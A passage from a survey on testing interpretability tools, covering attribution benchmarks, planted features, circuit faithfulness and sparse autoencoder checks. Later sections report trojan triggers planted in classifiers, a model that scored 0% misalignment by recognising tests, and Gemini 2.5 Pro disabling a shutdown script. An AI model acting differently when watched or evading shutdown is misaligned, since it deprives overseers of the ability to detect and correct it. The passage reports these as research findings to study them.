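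Yang and Kim defined three scores:

- **Model contrast** is the average attribution of the object's pixels in the object model, minus their average attribution in the scene model.
- **Input dependence** is the percentage of images in which the scene model's map gives the object less attribution than the scenery it covers. For 86.7% of the images that the scene model classified correctly, removing the object raised its confidence.
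- **Input independence** uses a picture of a dog, adjusted so that adding it to a scene hardly changes the model's logits. The score is the percentage of images in which the attribution of that area changes by less than 10%.

Among the attribution maps, Grad-CAM scored best on model contrast. The plain gradient did well on the other two scores but poorly on contrast. Maps from Guided Backpropagation barely changed between models and always showed the outline of the dog. On the third test, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the ineffective dog much more attribution in over 80% of the images.

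Model contrast is hard to game with a method that ignores the model. An edge detector produces the same map for both models, so it scores about zero. Input independence can be gamed this way, because a map with the same value at every pixel would score 100%.

In a graded version of the test, Yang and Kim varied how many scene classes contained dogs. A dog is a strong clue to the scene if it appears only in bamboo forests, but useless if it appears everywhere. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a model could still recognise the scene from the background alone. Yang and Kim's check weakens this objection, since removing the dog generally hurt accuracy on bamboo forests more when fewer classes contained dogs.

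### Labels that only the planted feature can predict

Zhou and colleagues make the planted feature necessary by destroying the other clues. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Take photographs of two bird species. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise.
2. Alter the images according to their new labels, for example by adding a watermark to the positive ones.
3. Train a model on the new labels and measure its accuracy.

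A model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, the bird is uninformative about the label, so such a model can only guess. Its chance of classifying at least 95% of 200 test images correctly is less than one in 10<sup>43</sup>. The guarantee weakens as r rises. With r = 0.9, a model needs the watermark only to exceed 90% accuracy, and with r = 1 it can reach 100% using the bird alone.

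One test used 100 ResNet-34 models, each trained with r = 0.5 on a pair of similar species and one of five alterations: blur, brightness, hue, noise or a watermark. Accuracy exceeded 95% in 70% of the runs, and in those models nearly all the attribution should fall inside the altered area. SHAP did best. When the altered area covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed 69% of its attribution there on average, compared with 40% for a random map.

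The correct area has to include places where an alteration is missing. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A model could use only the top edge, classifying an image as negative when there is no watermark there. A faithful map of a negative image would then highlight the empty top edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore count both edges as correct. In their experiments, the methods were often better at finding a watermark than at showing that its absence mattered.

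A similar test used beer reviews with random labels. Every article became "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones, so only the articles could predict the label. The classifier was more than 97% accurate, but the articles received only 8.6% of its total attention weight, close to their 7.9% share of the words. In another version, only the articles in the second half of each review predicted the label. Over 11 training runs, those articles received 12.0% of the attention on average, while the articles that didn't predict the label received 12.6%.

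This may be because the network computes attention over vectors that already combine information from neighbouring words, so a high weight on "beer" could pass on information about the "the" before it. The prediction would be right, but someone reading the weights would look at the wrong word.

### Simple and complex rules

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) control the whole rule that a model has to learn. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses small black images with up to three white objects at random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Each object can be absent, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations.

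Under one simple rule, the label is 1 whenever the large box is present. Under one of the complex rules, the label depends on the small box if the large box is present, and on the letter if it isn't. The researchers train a network on every combination for which the rule defines a label, then measure its accuracy on new images of each combination.

This is a stronger check than overall accuracy because some combinations differ by only one object. In the example with four models, it would mean adding (0,1) and (1,0) to the training data, so AND and OR would have to give different answers on inputs seen in training.

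An attribution method passes on a combination if more than half of its attribution falls on the objects the rule uses. With simple rules, most methods passed on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation did not. Under the same rule, adding an irrelevant object drew attribution away from the relevant one.

With complex rules, the average share on the right objects was mostly below half. Only a variant of LRP succeeded on every combination counted, and only for one of the five complex rules. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule the network had learned.

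Some of these failures may be due to the answer key. Kim and colleagues verify the predicted labels, but the maps explain scores. If changing the letter moves a logit from 5 to 8, the label may stay the same, yet a faithful map should give the letter some credit. The key also leaves out missing objects. Under the complex rule above, an image with only the large box has label 0 because the small box is absent, but the key marks only the large box. A missing box has no fixed position for a map to highlight.

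### Finding a trojan trigger

A trojan is a hidden association that someone implants in a model so that a particular trigger causes an unexpected output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used trojans to test 16 attribution methods from Captum, a standard software library.

They fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on data in which one in every 3,000 images contained a given trigger and had a false label. Each trigger was a 64 × 64-pixel patch at a random position in a 224 × 224 image. A smiley face made the model predict "bullfrog" for any image, and a green star made it label wallets as orangutans. They blurred the edges of the patches so that the model would not just learn to detect a sharp border.

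To check that the model used the triggers, the researchers added them to new images. The four patches produced the intended false prediction 92% to 98% of the time, which is direct evidence that the patches caused the predictions. The training images contained the same patches, so the effect is not a reaction to something unfamiliar.

The attribution test used 100 images with triggers and measured the correlation between each attribution map and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. It was run on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, with an edge detector as a control. Only Occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not.

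The test suits Occlusion, because covering most of a square trigger should disable the trojan. Casper and colleagues warn that Occlusion is known to struggle with small features, large features and sets of features, so it may not do as well on other kinds of fault.

The metric used to compare a map with the mask also affects which controls are hard to beat. The trigger covers about 8% of the image, so under average absolute difference, a blank map would have an error of about 0.08. A map that matched the mask perfectly inside the trigger but gave every other pixel a value of 0.1 would do worse, with an error of about 0.09. Correlation avoids this because it ignores a constant background.

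### Models that use only part of a planted feature

None of these checks shows which part of a planted feature the model uses. Suppose the model recognises the smiley face from a 16 × 16 pixel area around the mouth. A perfectly faithful map would highlight only that area, and its correlation with the full trigger mask would be 0.24. A map that filled the whole patch would score 1, although most of the highlighted pixels had no effect on the model's output. The mask is therefore an upper bound on what the model used, so attribution outside it is probably wrong, but a map that misses part of it may be right.

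Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *AttributionLab* about a network that learns to recognise squares, which could use the whole shape, the straight lines or just the corners. They also trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. It classified both images correctly, and its accuracy stayed at 100% when it was shown only the objects near the edge but fell to 50% when it was shown only the central ones. A benchmark that counted both objects as the ground truth would penalise an attribution map for correctly leaving out the central one.

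They conclude that the network completely ignored the central objects, which is slightly more than the test proves. Let e be the edge object and c the central one, each coded as +1 for the object from class 1, −1 for the object from class 0, and 0 if it is missing. A model that predicts class 1 when 3e + c − 2 is positive would get the same accuracies, even though its score depends on c.

Zhang and colleagues set the network's weights by hand. The network counts the pixels of several colours and reports the most common colour, so every coloured pixel matters equally. Integrated Gradients passed their test when it started from the true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed when it started from black. They stress that the test can only expose unreliable methods, because a method that passes on one network may fail on others.

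Since the right answer is known, they could also test the removal tests. They built one version of the network that ignores unfamiliar colours and another in which such colours cause unpredictable outputs, as they might in a trained network. They then compared the ranking of attribution methods from each removal test with the ranking from the known answer. These are the rank correlations:

| Removal test | Unfamiliar colours ignored | Unpredictable response |
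|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the change in output matches their total attribution. All three tests became less accurate when the network responded unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs, and the insertion ranking became essentially unrelated to the ground truth. The size of the effect depends on how the researchers designed the unpredictable response, so it may differ in trained networks. Insertion was a mediocre guide even without that response, so unfamiliar inputs are not its only problem.

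Many benchmarks still use trained models and assume that an accurate model relies on the planted feature. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for testing attributions on time series, relies on the argument that an accurate model probably uses the only feature that distinguishes the classes. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) makes a similar assumption about geometric shapes on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Accuracy is reasonable evidence that the model isn't using the background, but the model could still tell triangles from circles by a single corner. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids the problem by using handcrafted models, much as other researchers build language models with known circuits.

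Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the trained model and measure how it uses an object's parts. They generate an object from separate parts, such as a bird with wings and a beak, then generate it again without one part and record the change in the model's output. Redrawing the whole object leaves no gap to fill. However, removing one part at a time misses redundant evidence, as in the single-deletion test of Hesse and colleagues.

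### Outlines drawn by experts

Comparing an attribution map with a doctor's outline of a tumour lacks a planted ground truth, because nobody has made the model use the tumour. Two medical studies from 2026 compared the overlap between map and outline with the results of removal tests.

Akter et al. used 3,064 brain scans showing three types of tumour. An extra training objective made one classifier's Grad-CAM maps more consistent across flipped and cropped scans. The objective did not use the tumour outlines, but the maps overlapped more with them. The highest-scoring pixel fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of scans, up from 27.2%, and the share of attribution inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%.

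The removal tests showed no consistent improvement. The insertion score got better, but the deletion score got worse. Both models scored 0.57 on a third test, which removes whole regions of the image. The greater overlap could mean that the new model relies more on the tumour, that the maps describe the model better, or just that the extra objective changed the shape of the maps.

Earlier research had shown that cues outside the tumour can predict its type in this dataset, including the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. This matters most for pituitary tumours. Both models classified these with over 94% accuracy, but the highest-scoring pixel was inside the tumour in only 7.1% of scans for the ordinary model and 12.7% for the other. The tumour outlines can't be used to tell whether the maps are poor or correctly show that the models use something else.

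Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied a transformer that classifies breast scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. In their example of a malignant scan, every method that explains a particular class highlighted the lesion. The deletion scores of these methods, averaged over the three classes, nevertheless differed widely when the researchers used attention masking, which stops the transformer from using the chosen patches:

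| Method | Attention masking (low is good) | Black patches (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.347 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.346 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.352 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.358 |
| Random ranking | 0.512 | 0.355 |

With black patches, the same methods were almost indistinguishable from a random ranking. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that clinical plausibility can't be used to judge the quality of an explanation. The classifier was only 57% accurate, so it may often have relied on something other than the lesion, and a faithful map should then highlight that instead.

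Both studies measure faithfulness with removal tests, which have their own faults, so their results show that overlap and removal scores can disagree, but not which maps were right. A planted feature could help, because the evaluator would know at least one thing the model uses.

### Subtle cues and false alarms

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted features in medical images. One of their models estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. They added a hospital tag to the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that the tag predicted this class. In other experiments, they used stripes or a blurred background, and they repeated the tests on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

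To check whether a model relied on the tag, the researchers added it to images the model had not assigned to the tagged class and measured how many switched to that class. They considered a model reliant on the tag if more than 85% switched. To count as normal, a model had to stay below 10% for all three planted features and every class.

They then gave both kinds of model images with the tag and compared the attribution maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A similarity of 1 means that the two are identical:

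| Method | Hands, model uses tag | Hands, normal model | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps of normal models often resembled the ideal map nearly as much as the maps in the first and third columns did, and for gradients on dogs they resembled it more. A user would see the tag highlighted whether or not the model relied on it, which the first and third columns alone would not show. Guided Backpropagation had the highest similarity in every column, probably because a printed tag has sharp edges. A test with a planted feature therefore needs a second model that ignores the feature, as in BAM's model contrast.

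None of the methods reliably revealed that a model relied on the blurred background. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that SHAP detected faint watermarks less well than obvious ones. These results are worrying because people can often spot a large tag or watermark without help, and need explanations most for cues they would otherwise miss.

Users also have to know what to look for. If they examine only images without the tag, no map can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, and warned half of them about possible false cues. For classifiers that relied on such a cue, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not people had been warned, so the maps lowered confidence but not enough for people to reject the model. Only participants who had both a warning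 and TCAV, a method that tests for a concept chosen by the user, gave a median rating of 2.

Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. Passing an easy test is much weaker evidence that a method will pass harder ones. When Kim and colleagues replaced SMERF's black backgrounds with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results fell far short of the threshold, even with simple rules.

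More natural planted features would make these tests more realistic, but they are harder to plant. Casper and colleagues trained models to mislabel photographs that naturally contained a particular object, such as calling any image with a fork a cicada. These triggers worked on only 31% to 43% of new images, compared with at least 92% for the patches. The researchers used only the patches to test attribution methods. If a fork usually fails to trigger the wrong label, a map that doesn't highlight it may well be correct.

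## The same problem in tests of circuits and learned features

Feature attribution explains a model's output in terms of its input. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the steps in between, by working out what the internal parts of a network do. It usually has no answer key either, so researchers score its tools by changing activations and recording the output, much as removal tests change pixels. Four terms come up throughout:

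- **Activation patching** runs the model on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another input.
- **Ablation** removes a component by replacing its activation with something less informative, such as zero or an average.
- A **circuit** is a set of components and connections that supposedly does most of the work on one task.
- A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned collection.

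Changing an activation can give the later layers inputs outside their training distribution, just as a half-grey photograph does to an image classifier. Zhang and McMillan acknowledged this problem when they set channels to zero to check saliency maps.

Many of the studies use a task called indirect object identification. Given "After Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna", the name that has appeared only once.

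### Patching a direction that the model does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can have exactly the expected effect without changing the part of the network that normally produces that effect. Their smallest example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2·h2 + h3. Since h2 is always 0, the output is always x and comes entirely from h3. The value h1 also equals x but isn't connected to the output, while h2 would affect the output if it varied.

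Suppose we run the network on x = 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and patch in activations from x = 5, which are (5, 0, 5). We patch only along the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally. Between the two inputs, h1 differs by 4 and h2 by 0, and the patch splits this difference equally, adding 2 to both h1 and h2. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The direction therefore appears to carry x, even though h3 hasn't changed and no real input gives h2 a value of 2.

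They found something similar in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Previous research on indirect object identification had found no significant contribution from one of its MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. Makelov and colleagues searched this layer with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction whose patching changes the output as desired. The patch came from the same sentence with the two names introduced in the opposite order, and the aim was to make the model predict the wrong name. At 100%, the model would on average have no preference left for the right name:

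| Patched part of the layer | Reduction in preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| Whole layer | −8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the layer's output | 13.5% |
| Only the part that can't | 0% |

The part that can't affect the output acts like h1 in the small network. It differs between the two sentences, and the patch transfers this difference to the part that can affect the output. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this layer have no effect on its output, so there are many such combinations for a search to find.

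DAS did better in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Patching the learned direction there had an effect of 140.7%, and removing the corresponding disconnected part reduced this only to 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues conclude from this and other experiments that the direction does carry the order of the names.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) mention in *Whose Effect Is It?* that other researchers dispute the interpretation of the MLP result. The small network shows why the interpretation is open to dispute. If we described its hidden layer with rotated axes, the supposedly illusory direction would be the one that carries x. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but find it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain pairs of directions whose effects normally cancel out.

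Tanyel and Ayvaz examine the more general puzzle of why patching a learned part of an activation often has a larger effect than patching the whole. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. Suppose the output is 3·h1 − 2·h2, and h1 and h2 are both 0 for one input and both 1 for another. Patching both raises the output by 1. Patching only h1 raises it by 3, because the patch leaves out h2, which would have lowered it by 2. If h1 and h2 are always equal in real data, the patched state (1, 0) is also out-of-distribution, as in the example with four models.

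DAS usually rewards larger effects, so it tends to select parts like h1. On film reviews, a DAS direction in the last internal state of a small Qwen model had three times the effect of replacing the whole input. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead of seeking the largest possible effect. The direction's effect dropped to near that target, and the same happened across fourteen models.

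Patching the whole state at the same place is therefore a useful control. The MLP direction fails it badly, scoring 46.7% while the whole state scores −8%. But the residual-stream direction also scores higher than the whole state, 140.7% to 123.6%, so such a result shows that a direction's score is inflated but doesn't prove that the direction is wrong.

Interventions commonly produce unnatural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that DAS, SAE reconstructions, and patches that add the average difference between two classes all moved activations away from their natural distribution. This can be harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a hidden pathway, such as a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs.

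They illustrate this with a small network in which adding the average difference makes the network classify two class B inputs as class A. They attribute the switch to a hidden unit, but by their own numbers this is true of only one input. The other input switches class through a unit that class A normally uses. A researcher who looked only at the outputs couldn't tell the two cases apart.

To partly fix the problem, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that pulls patched activations towards natural ones with the same meaning. On artificial data, using this penalty alone reduced the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the patches still had the intended effect over 99% of the time. They warn that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller.

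### How the choice of ablation changes a circuit's score

To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still performs the task. For indirect object identification, the usual faithfulness score is

100 × (logit of right name − logit of wrong name, circuit only) / (the same difference, full model).

The best-known circuit for this task, in GPT-2 Small, originally scored 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested it with other reasonable settings. They ablated either whole components or the connections between them, either at all positions in the text or only at those the circuit specifies. They replaced activations with either averages or values from a sentence containing different names. The score ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the combination. The median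 was well above 100% when they ablated connections at the positions the circuit specifies, which they consider the closest match to the original hypothesis.

A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the difference in logits is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another for the full model, and 2 on both for the circuit. Averaging the differences first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%)/2, or 125%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit too. Some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model gave the two names nearly equal logits.

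Whether a connection belongs to a circuit can depend on what replaces its activation, so these differences aren't just measurement noise. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, which reports the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection isn't part of the circuit if its activation is replaced with one from another input, because the replacement changes nothing, but it is if the activation is replaced with zero, because that destroys the position information.

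An earlier study had tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this model and concluded that they failed to recover the full circuit. The algorithms replaced activations with ones from other inputs, but the reference circuit was based on replacing them with zeros. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to match the algorithms' method, and made all three algorithms work with connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

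The same choice of comparison changed the winner in the linear deletion example. Zero ablation includes whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all, while replacing activations with averages over similar sentences isolates how it chooses between names. Both are sensible things to measure, but a score is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which one it measures.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for ablation and repeats its main experiments with averages. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with averages, but that the circuits found with patching were unsatisfying.

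*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) gives an example of a misleading score. On several languages, a Llama model retained the most accuracy when the researchers kept a set of attention heads labelled "near-zero" and zeroed the rest. Yet removing those heads did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The researchers suggest that the high score may come from redundancy, or from removing other heads that interfere with the task.

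Random controls help, but they can be too easy to beat. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit beat all of its controls. This rules out that any set of that size would do. However, a small random set may contain no unbroken path from input to output, so beating it is only weak evidence that the circuit is right in detail. Scattered random pixels were a similarly weak control in ROAR.

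### High scores from random networks

Researchers often judge an SAE by how accurately it reconstructs activations and how easy its features are to describe. For the second test, a language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description. It then uses this description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activate the feature.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied these tests to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on copies with random weights, the same check that Adebayo and colleagues used on saliency maps. In many settings, the descriptions and reconstructions scored about as well on the random models as on the trained ones, although the gap in description scores was wider for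 small models.

As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's internal representation with fresh noise every time the word appeared. Description scores fell almost to chance. A random network with fixed representations responds consistently to the same word, so an SAE can find a feature for "Tuesday", and another model can describe it correctly. That description may be a faithful account of a very simple computation, but its score doesn't show that the network has learned anything.

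A measure of how many different words activate each feature did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as they should if the features become more abstract. In the random models, features mostly responded to only one or a few words, even in later layers.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made part of the SAE random. One version used fixed random directions as its features. Another fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. A third let the directions move, but only while their cosine similarity to the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. These baselines came close to ordinary SAEs on the standard tests:

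| Test | Partly random SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Good results from the completely fixed versions are therefore stronger evidence against the tests.

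Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Accurate reconstruction therefore did not guarantee that an SAE had found the known directions. When all the directions were equally common, the fourth SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so finding them was at least possible in that case.

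A false hypothesis about an algorithm can also earn a perfect score. Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements an algorithm by mapping the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Researchers take the activations that supposedly represent one variable, swap them between two inputs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The percentage of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. DAS uses a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map.

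Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. Their main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has an activation that produces it. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from the activations, itself compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and return an activation that produces that output.

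The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. For indirect object identification, their algorithm had a single internal variable recording the order of the names. A flexible non-linear map reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples, even on Pythia models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model. Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this exploit, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which may be false.

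### Models with known circuits and a shared benchmark

The tiny transformer with a known program is one kind of answer key, but its weights come from a compiler, unlike those of ordinary models. The InterpBench benchmark (2024) uses transformers trained to implement chosen circuits. If a tool misses the circuit in such a model, that is good evidence against the tool, provided the tool and the answer key use the same ablation. Finding the circuit is weaker evidence for the tool, because a model forced to learn a particular circuit may be unusually tidy. With ordinary training, though, the evaluator can't be sure which algorithm the model has learned.

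Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, combined one model of this kind with tests on ordinary language models. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the variables of an algorithm. It covers indirect object identification, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For the model with a known circuit, it measures how well a tool ranks the true connections above the others. For ordinary models, the faithfulness of a circuit C is

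f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is a difference in logits, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. The benchmark computes f for circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, and summarises the curve in two ways. One is the area under the curve, where higher is better. The other is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better.

The two scores can favour different circuits, because f can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. If f is 1.3 at almost every size, the first score is about 1.3 and the second about 0.3. A circuit that matches the model exactly gets 1 and 0, which is worse on the first score but better on the second. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend the first score for finding what helps performance and the second for explaining everything the model does.

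The benchmark fixes the replacement inputs, so competitors can't choose a convenient ablation, and its private test set makes memorising answers harder. Neither measure ensures that the chosen ablation is correct. Mueller and colleagues favour replacing activations with those from other inputs, because each component then takes only values that occur in normal runs. But a circuit test combines values from two runs, and that combination may never occur in a normal run, even if each value does.

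DAS came first in the track for finding variables, while SAE features did no better than individual neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods in a later competition on the same benchmark. These methods may have found variables that linear maps miss, or their maps may have computed part of the variables themselves, as in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues. Training the same maps on networks with random weights would help distinguish these explanations.

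### Google DeepMind's case for proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (late 2025) argues for judging interpretability research by whether it helps with a practical safety problem. The mechanistic interpretability team that wrote it had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs. The team measured progress by how accurately an SAE with a given number of active features reproduced the model's activations, but couldn't say what a smaller error would let them do.

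Researchers learned more by testing SAEs on practical tasks. For example, they expected classifiers built on SAE features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not. SAEs were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

The team now recommends that researchers start with a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help artificial general intelligence turn out well. They should then choose a proxy task they can measure on current models and try the simplest methods first. The key test of a proxy is whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal. The task can still be about understanding a model. In one study, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked others, who didn't know the goal, to discover it. The hidden goal was a planted ground truth, like the triggers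 in image models.

Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, mainly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

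*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes an investigation that required no access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

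Such tasks are well justified when the aim is practical. Someone who only wants to edit facts has no reason to object to a partly random SAE that edits them as well as an ordinary one. But good results on a practical task don't show that the explanation behind the method is right. The 8% in the Sonnet audit also comes from a model with altered activations, so some of it could be a side effect of the change. Google DeepMind acknowledge that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty.

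They also warn that optimising a proxy too hard can defeat its purpose. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could get a perfect score on a benchmark but still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could fail, to test it on different data, and to replace it if it stops tracking the goal.

This advice doesn't specify how anyone would notice a problem. It doesn't specify who should run the checks, when to run them, or what result would count as failure. Comparing the proxy with the goal directly is rarely possible, because the goal usually concerns future models. In the Sonnet audit, a rate of exactly 0% was suspicious enough to prompt a closer look, but a fall from 8% to 5% for the same reason might have passed as progress.

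## What makes a proxy task valid

To notice that a proxy has stopped tracking its goal, an evaluator has to decide beforehand what a sound test looks like and which results would count as failure. The cases so far differ on these points:

| Test | What the evaluator queries | Queries in distribution? | Original model tested? | Can the mask leak the label? | Answer key? | Known exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
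| Deletion and insertion | Images with some pixels replaced | Rarely | Yes | Its shape can suggest an object | No | Searching for the best-scoring map; choosing a convenient replacement value |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | The highlighted words, or the text without them | Rarely | Yes, but the developer may supply it | Yes, if the model recognises masked text | No | A wrapper that detects masked text |
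| ROAR | Images without the top-ranked pixels | Yes, for the retrained networks | No | Yes | No | Blurring the map |
| ROAD | Images with gaps filled from nearby pixels | More often | Yes | Less easily | No | Blurring the map |
| EVAL-X | The selected features | Partly | No, a separate evaluator | Not through a code learned from masks | No | Picking words typical of the predicted label |
| Training on masked inputs | Masked inputs | Mostly | Only if users get the retrained model | Not if training masks are random | No | None shown, but a search could find masks that training covered badly |
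| Planted features | Ordinary inputs with the feature added | Yes | Yes, but the evaluator built it | There is no mask | Partly | Highlighting whatever is conspicuous |
| Circuit tests | Altered activations | Often not | Yes | There is no mask, but a flexible map can compute the answer | Only for built-in circuits | Unrestricted maps; unused directions |

Each weakness in the table suggests a condition that a valid test should meet:

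- The evaluator queries the model only on kinds of input that it was trained to handle.
- The model under test is the one that users want explained.
- A map gets no credit for the shape of its mask.
- If there is a planted feature, the evaluator has checked that the model uses it.
- Rankings made without the model score badly.
- The score remains a good guide after people have tried hard to raise it.

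No test in the table meets all the criteria, partly because some of them conflict. If a model was trained without masked inputs, the evaluator can either test it on unfamiliar inputs or retrain it, which produces a different model. Planted features avoid this choice, but they require a model built for the purpose. Deleting one fixed patch at a time prevents a method from gaining points through the shape of its mask, but it misses evidence that appears in two places.

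### True to the model or true to the data

Realistic queries can also conflict with informative ones, a problem researchers have debated for years with Shapley values. To compute a Shapley value, a method needs the model's output when only some features are known, so it has to fill in the others. The marginal version draws the missing values from the data without regard to the known ones, so it may query impossible combinations. The conditional version draws only values that occur together with the known ones.

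Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. The effect of one input is therefore what happens to the output when someone sets that input and leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. Their example, the model f = x1 on data in which x1 and x2 are always equal, is one of the four models in the earlier toy example.

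Suppose (0,0) and (1,1) are equally common, so the average output is ½. At (1,1), the conditional version infers x1 = 1 from x2 = 1, so learning x2 first raises the expected output to 1. Learning x2 second adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives x2 a credit of ¼, although the model ignores it. In the marginal version, x2 gets nothing in either order. The same calculation for all four models gives:

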